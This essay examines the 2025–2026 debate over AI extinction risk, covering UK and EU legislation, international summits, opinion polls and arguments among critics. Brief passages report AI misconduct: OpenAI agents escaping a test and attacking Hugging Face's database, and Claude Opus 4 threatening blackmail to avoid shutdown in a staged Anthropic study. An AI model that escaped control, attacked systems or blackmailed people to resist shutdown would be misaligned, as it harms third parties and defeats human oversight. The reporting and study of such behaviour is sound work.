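On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that members disagreed about whether a moratorium could work. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, cited treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can make agreements in dangerous times. He also argued that a country can set a limit before anyone is able to cross it. His example was the philosopher Mary Warnock's committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days.

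Baroness Neville-Jones agreed about the danger but thought a moratorium impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, called a moratorium unenforceable. He instead proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on giving the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, legal power to examine them. Lord Strasburger admitted that enforcement would be very hard but saw no alternative. None of the members, who had four minutes each, explained in detail how inspectors would enforce a moratorium or why they could not.

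The government rejected the idea. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports a minister's argument that Britain would best protect itself by leading in AI development and use. This does not address Hunt's concern that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, whichever country leads.

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that more than a year later there was still no bill. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced one that the campaign group ControlAI had written. It would ban systems able to endanger national security by overriding or evading human authorities, restrict work that could lead to them, and require ministers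 to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel says that more than 125 parliamentarians see superintelligence as a security threat and want binding rules. The government would not support the bill, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without its help. However, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures.

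The European Union's debate led to binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no special rules for them. Members of the European Parliament added some in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy then argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European startups. The compromise kept binding rules, and Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

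The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold, but in Europe it triggers duties rather than a halt. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess. Companies may ignore the code if they can show that they comply with the law in another way. Industry groups kept resisting, and in June 2025 one asked the EU to pause the act.

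### Summits, China and the United Nations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was the first time so many governments had formally raised the subject together, but they set no limits on anyone. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

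Governments then shifted their attention to growth. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told attendees that nobody would win the future of AI by worrying about safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Twycross (2025), a British minister, said Britain agreed with much of it but thought it didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, and put more emphasis on economic development and access to the technology.

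The change is clearer still in the Carolina Principles, which the G20 group of large economies adopted in September 2026. Forkast reports that all 20 members, including the United States, China and the EU, endorsed them. The principles advise against new regulators specifically for AI and favour using each industry's existing rules. Those rules suit an AI that reads medical scans, because a medical regulator already checks such products, but no industry's regulator is responsible for a system that no longer obeys anyone.

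China's official position is that development and safety matter equally, that people must keep AI under control, and that the United Nations should take the lead. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It also objects to countries using safety as a reason to deny technology to others, an objection the Global Times raised when it criticised Amodei's essay. Guidance from Chinese officials mentions loss of control, but China's binding AI rules have mainly concerned content, labelling and the registration of public services. American advocates of an agreement can cite China's position, but it does not show that Beijing would accept inspections.

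Talks between the United States and China have produced one narrow result. Officials from both countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks on safety guardrails and testing. During the week of the visit, Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to discuss a ban on superintelligence. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

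Smaller groups have tried to go ahead without the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

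Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN already had a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can make binding rules. Guterres's deadline is ambitious, given that countries took more than a decade to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hunt cited as a model, and another four years to bring it into force.

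### Which rules are binding?

By December 2026 a few governments had turned their deliberations into law, and the laws differ greatly in strength.

| Law | In force | Threshold | Largest fine | Can officials withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, from the EU market |
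| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | No |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. Europe's law is therefore much more likely than SB 53 to change what a company does, and it applies to American labs that sell there. But an order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop a lab in California from using it for its own research, where recursive self-improvement would begin.

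Legislators have found it easier to make companies disclose their risks than to limit those risks. Disclosure costs little, and developers who already publish safety plans can comply without changing much. It also gives legislators information they would need to write stricter rules. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act limits how capable a model may become. Bills that would set such a limit have not reached a vote in Congress or won the UK government's support.

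## Is the public taking part?

In early summer 2026, many American voters already thought AI could be disastrous, but few ranked it as a main concern, so politicians had little reason to spend time on the danger. Between July and September, the subject moved from specialist newsletters to the evening news.

### How the warnings reached a mass audience

The change began on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's models had escaped from their test and, working with a large number of other agents, attacked Hugging Face's database over several days. According to Common Dreams, nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other incidents.

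*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, dates the wider public's alarm to this incident. Researchers had described escapes of this kind for years, but only as a possibility, and reporters now had a real case with a date and a victim. The attack was still far from a threat to human survival.

The bigger shock came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from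 the company's valuation. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was warning about what the race would push companies to do later. On CNN he said the danger could grow dramatically in 2027 or 2028, once AI could do AI research by itself, and he told Fox News that some people in the field expected this within six months.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts within a few hours and said Coxon was correct. In that reply, Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction in the next decade. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

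Some retellings changed Hubinger's dates. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) gave the estimate as more than 10% "this decade", meaning by about 2030. Hubinger's period runs until 2036, so the original estimate is still worrying, but less so than the retelling.

Mint reported more than 125 million views for Coxon's announcement, and Common Dreams reported 153 million in the first 36 hours. By 13 September, paddo put the count at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement received when he left OpenAI in 2024 over similar worries. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, and can count the same person more than once, so the number of people who read Coxon's post is far lower than 169 million. The comparison with Leike is more useful because views of both posts are counted the same way.

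News organisations followed quickly. The day after the resignation, Axios published a guide for general readers that explained P(doom), described how AI might cause a catastrophe, and pointed out that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds. On 15 September NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), which discussed whether and how AI could wipe out humanity. By then the head of Anthropic had published his first essay on pacing, so reporters had a proposal to cover as well as a warning.

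Later that month, some researchers tried to reach people who would never see a post on X. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video testimonies from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a project called frominside.ai. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, described the labs as racing each other blindfolded. Participants also said the labs celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

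These speakers volunteered for a project about danger, so their views don't show what a typical employee thinks. But some of them did more than warn. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, also criticized a remedy. He told Reuters that the labs' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement before slowing down. His criticism reached newspaper readers as well as specialists.

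It is harder to tell how much of the news about AI concerns extinction. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI's panel, analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage. They found that discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control had become more common. Their data end a decade before Coxon resigned. The view counts and headlines of September 2026 show that the subject reached a great many people, but not what share of that month's AI coverage it took up.

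### Do people want to stop, or to slow down?

From 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news organisation Politico. It asked them whether AI is already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether developers should carry on for the sake of significant benefits. IrtaFax (2026) reports that, depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose the pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to carry on.

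Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every country polled, but they passed 50% only in Britain, and by less than the 2.2-point margin of error. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* overstates this support when it says that a majority wants a pause. Support was lowest in Germany. Even people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favored a pause, though only by 44% to 40%.

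Other polls give very different figures for the United States. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause. A year later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that less than a third wanted to stop. Most of the gap probably comes from the answer choices the polls offered.

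| Poll | Sample | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Support or oppose an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or carry on for the benefits | 45% to 51% |
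| Quinnipiac, 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Four options about pace, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |

In the Quinnipiac poll another 47% wanted companies to slow down. People who would choose a pause over carrying on regardless may well prefer slower development when a pollster offers it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference among 2,051 adults whom YouGov questioned from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but few wanted development to stop. Campaigners who say that two-thirds of Americans support a pause and opponents who say that fewer than a third want to stop can therefore both be telling the truth.

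How many people say they fear AI also depends on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", but a person who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. In the Politico poll, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but on average only 12% thought this almost certain.

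In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Many of the researchers who warn the public, including Coxon and Hubinger, worry most about autonomous agents. Misuse could also kill on a mass scale, so people who worry more about it have not necessarily ignored the worst outcomes.

#### Where people agree

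In polls, people are much less divided over rules for AI than over halting its development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

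President Trump's main argument against slowing down therefore persuades only part of his own country. It is more popular with his voters, nearly half of whom told Public First that America should not fall behind even if staying ahead means taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind in exchange for safety, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, questioned why a country has to do something just because its rival is doing it. She did not say what should happen if China then gets ahead, which experts also disagree about.

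Neither political party has broad public trust on AI, and neither do the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% preferred the Democrats on AI, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Americans and Britons are also gloomier about AI than most. Gallup found that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, in which half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral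 answer about AI's merits or did not know. People who feel hopeful about AI, or have no firm opinion of it, can still want AI slowed down. Almost half of Germans in the Politico poll chose a pause.

### Was September a passing panic?

Worry about AI's threat to humanity was common long before Coxon became known. In May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, Quinnipiac polled 1,819 American adults. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help.

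Quinnipiac has also asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In late September it was 53%. The rise came before the Hugging Face incident, and neither the incident nor Coxon's resignation produced another rise. This is fairly good evidence that September's alarm made an existing worry more prominent rather than creating one. But the question is about daily life, and someone can come to fear superintelligence without expecting harm from the chatbot they use at work.

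Both of the large American polls from late September took place within three weeks of the resignation, too soon to show whether the alarm lasted. A Russian poll is later. Naked Science, a popular science website, and the polling company Russian Field questioned 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November. They asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% thought the fears definitely justified and 41% thought them more justified than not, while 31% thought them exaggerated. (The newspaper calls the total more than 60%, but the two figures add up to 59%.)

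In the Russian poll, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of AI. A single poll can't show whether worry in Russia was growing or fading by November, but this one shows that worry about losing control of AI extends well beyond the countries where the warnings started.

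### Why does a fear of extinction decide so few votes?

The clearest evidence on priorities comes from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

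That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and gave AI priority. Roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with about one in 17 of all voters. Rounding makes these ratios imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter considered it a top issue.

Perhaps some respondents did not mean it, since saying "likely" to a pollster commits them to nothing. Others may have meant it but expected extinction to be far off, or thought voting could do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that people relate to *The Terminator*, the film in which robots kill nearly everyone, but that he could do nothing to control AI. His main worry was that self-driving lorries would take his job. Similarly, many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or more,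 but very few name it as their greatest worry.

AI ranks higher in surveys that let people name more concerns or look further ahead. In June 2026 Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. According to GZERO Media (2026), AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers.

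AI also ranked highly in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which covered 1,221 adults in April 2026. Government corruption came first, frightening 61.1% of people, while AI harming politics came third, at 51.9%, and AI harming the economy came seventh. Neither AI fear is about extinction. The survey included specific questions about AI for the first time, so the ranking doesn't show whether these fears had grown, though Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* presents it as AI entering the top ten for the first time.

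All of these priority surveys predate September, when the warnings became headline news. The AP reported that by October AI did feature prominently in major election races, mostly because of the data centres that run it. Disputes over data centres are usually about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, so a vote against a data centre, whether in a candidate race or on a local ballot measure, is weak evidence of concern about severe risks.

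### Do people think it over, or only react?

Neil Chilson, who directs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Politico's readers that the public is reacting with fear to a technology it has little experience with, as it did in earlier technology panics. A third of the people in the six-country poll had never used AI software or had used it very rarely, so he thinks they know AI mostly through frightening predictions.

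Experience with AI does seem to matter somewhat. In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI every week feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. But 46% is still a large share, and part of the gap may exist because people who already dislike AI avoid using it. The trend over time also counts against Chilson. Between 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to more than half, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good rose too. In any case, people learn very little about whether anyone could control a superintelligence by using a chatbot to write emails.

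People change their answers when they are given different facts. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024 that tested opinion on AI at work in different situations. Support for strict regulation was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. Right-wing and left-wing respondents started from different positions, but the situation affected both. So people were weighing harms against benefits, at least on a subject they know from their own lives.

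*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others saw headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the accusation that warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms. It also suggests that many people's opinions on extinction are not firm, since a headline can change them.

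Briefly mentioning opposition to a pause may also affect support for it. In 2023 YouGov found that 58% to 61% of US adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research. Another survey that year closely followed YouGov's question but added that other technology leaders disagreed, and estimated support at 51%. The drop is hard to interpret because the second survey also left out how many people had signed the letter calling for a pause, and one of YouGov's own versions mentioned the opposition and still found 60% in favour.

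In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans wanted policy debates to focus, on average, 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. But science can't settle how much danger is acceptable, and the public has as much standing as any expert to decide that.

#### What happens when people hear both sides

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about a subject if it had time to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample of people and send them a briefing with arguments on each side. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. Some organisers also survey a control group that takes no part in the discussions, to check whether opinion was changing anyway.

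Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a public forum for Meta in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave, for example whether a chatbot may act like a human or remember earlier conversations. Participants tended to accept both as long as users know about it, and on the whole their opinion of AI improved somewhat during the forum. However, the forum was about everyday chatbots, and the company that commissioned it sells them.

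A citizens' assembly goes further by asking its members to write recommendations together. While Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council in early 2024, it brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to develop a vision for AI in Europe. Sixty people are too few to measure national opinion precisely, but unlike people answering a ten-minute poll, they have time to question experts and reconsider their first reactions.

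Neither group had to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. That question would be harder to put to a panel than the one Cambridge gave its review board in 1976. The board had a specific laboratory to consider, experts who could explain how the containment worked, and a city council with the power to act on its answer.

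## Is the debate good enough to be called serious?

Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, conceded that people were discussing AI's extreme risks more than before and no longer systematically ridiculed them. He still thought they were not taking the risks seriously enough, and wondered how vividly decision-makers had imagined a catastrophe. Other critics complain instead that the warnings get more respect than their evidence deserves.

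### Can anyone test the predictions?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks predictions of extinction should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong. In a September 2026 CNN story carried by Scripps News, Khlaaf said that science requires falsifiability "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Khlaaf also pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, so an AI would first need some way in.

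Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, made a similar complaint about engineered plagues. Anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, Xing said, but attacks are rare because governments control the supply chains. He wants laws to be based on measurable evidence and a chain of physical steps. Nate Soares replied that the details don't matter, because a superintelligence could devise methods that nobody has thought of. That may be true, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because ruling out every proposed method would not refute it.

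Michael Vermeer's team at RAND partly met the demand for a test by searching for a workable extinction scenario. Such a search can refute the claim that AI cannot kill everyone by finding one workable scenario, but it cannot prove that claim, however many scenarios fail.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, objects to the percentages. He calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a number makes guesswork look like mathematics. Such a number is certainly hard to check afterwards. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the result will favour the second forecaster by only about five to four, because the first gave survival a probability of 80% and the second 99.9%.

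Kantrowitz's objection applies equally to people who say the risk is tiny. He accepts this and thinks it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely.

#### Predictions with nearer dates

Safety researchers also make predictions that people can check within a few years. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes a timeline for how much AI will speed up AI research. One early check is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is several months ahead of the timeline. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

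These forecasts could be tested, and some turned out to be wrong. But even if *AI 2027* is right about the speed of research, it could still be wrong about what happens afterwards.

Other predictions concern how AI will behave. If Bostrom was right about instrumental convergence, capable systems should sometimes resist being shut down, whatever their goals. In May 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to turn the model off. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had designed the scenario to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options.

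That July the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, defended it as a way to teach people what the risks look like. A staged demonstration can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The Hugging Face break-in is more informative about ordinary use, because nobody at OpenAI had intended it.

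Sceptics have also named signs to watch for. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence could do without humans only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were all fully automated. They call these developments "checkpoints" because people would see them coming and could intervene. They also expect robotics to keep lagging behind software.

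Bengio doubts that people would have so much time. He argues that an AI that matched the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which could speed up work on robotics as well as AI. So each side has described evidence that should worry the other. Fully automated supply chains do not exist, which fits the sceptics' account, but AI is already speeding up AI research, as Bengio feared.

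#### Answers that may come too late

Irving (2026), a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that people cannot wait for this evidence to settle the matter. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

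People often have to act before they know the answer, as the biologists did at Asilomar. But Irving's argument needs some independent reason to think the danger is real, or it would justify drastic precautions against any imaginable disaster. Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. The comparison fails if the probability is anywhere near Irving's estimate, or even a tenth of it. The nearer predictions matter so much because they can give people reasons to treat the danger as more than a bare possibility, even though they can't show that the chance is 50%.

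### Are the warnings marketing?

According to Kantrowitz, one of the two opinions that dominated public discussion in September 2026 was that the warnings are advertising. A product that might destroy the world sounds like one that no business can ignore, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of very clever men who build machines the rest of us cannot comprehend. In that myth, the danger is a sign of their genius. Ball doesn't think these men are necessarily lying, since they now seem to believe the myth themselves. He also complains that journalists rarely asked where the estimates by Coxon and Hubinger came from.

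Kantrowitz replies that calls for a slowdown hurt the companies whose staff make them. Politicians responded to the September warnings by demanding hearings and pauses, just as the labs needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. "If it’s a marketing attempt, it’s a massive failure," he wrote. He does think that speaking out can help the individuals who do it, because podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups await them. Coxon, however, also gave up unvested shares.

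Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November, so the warnings did not scare off investors. Nobody can tell whether the warnings raised or lowered the price.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that talk of extinction increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year after ChatGPT's release, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rapid development then made people worry. Uuk also has an interest in the answer, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Anyone who disagrees can still look for evidence that the warnings attracted the money.

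Even if AI companies were proven to have a commercial motive for their warnings, the danger would still need to be assessed. A motive at Anthropic also cannot explain why Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The suspicion of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a company could lose sales through public fear and still gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals more.

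### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the existential threat story a diversion used by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

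Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority must take away from other work. They also think remedies for different AI risks can conflict. Rules against publishing AI models might prevent someone from building a system that escapes control, but could also make models harder to scrutinize and help a few companies become monopolies. Richards and colleagues object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 statement did, but they don't want all research on it to stop.

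Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe for this reason. He answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. His answer is fair about public conversation, but it doesn't address the competition for money and legislators' time.

#### The experiments

The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) are directly relevant to this charge. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered them, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose a convenient hypothesis after seeing the results. They recruited participants through an online service, with samples balanced for gender and ideology.

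Participants read five headlines with opening passages on extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. In some studies, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing each harm. In others, they judged how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

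The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI is capable of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
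| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction hypothesis were right, these numbers should be negative. Only the fall of 0.42 in May is. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June study. The only clearly significant change in the table was the rise of 0.18 in February. In the June study, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

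These results are evidence against the distraction charge, but participants answered right after reading a handful of headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. Gebru and Richards also worry about regulators and funders, whom the experiments did not include.

Critics have a better example in Congress. If the draft Great American AI Act had passed with its block on state laws, people concerned about present harms would have temporarily lost California's law on training data in exchange for rules aimed largely at future harms. The later Frontier Act dropped most of that block.

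### Does anyone change their mind?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to find out why. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* summarises the outcome, and Rosenberg (2025) later published the work in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

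The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related risks. All 11 people in the concerned group were experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

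| Median | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

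Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from ignorance of the other side. Different expectations about the next few years were not the main source either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to operate on its own, including by avoiding deactivation outside a controlled setting. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

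The two groups disagreed much more about the longer term. They had different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These expectations rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected people to be in a similar position once AI far surpassed them.

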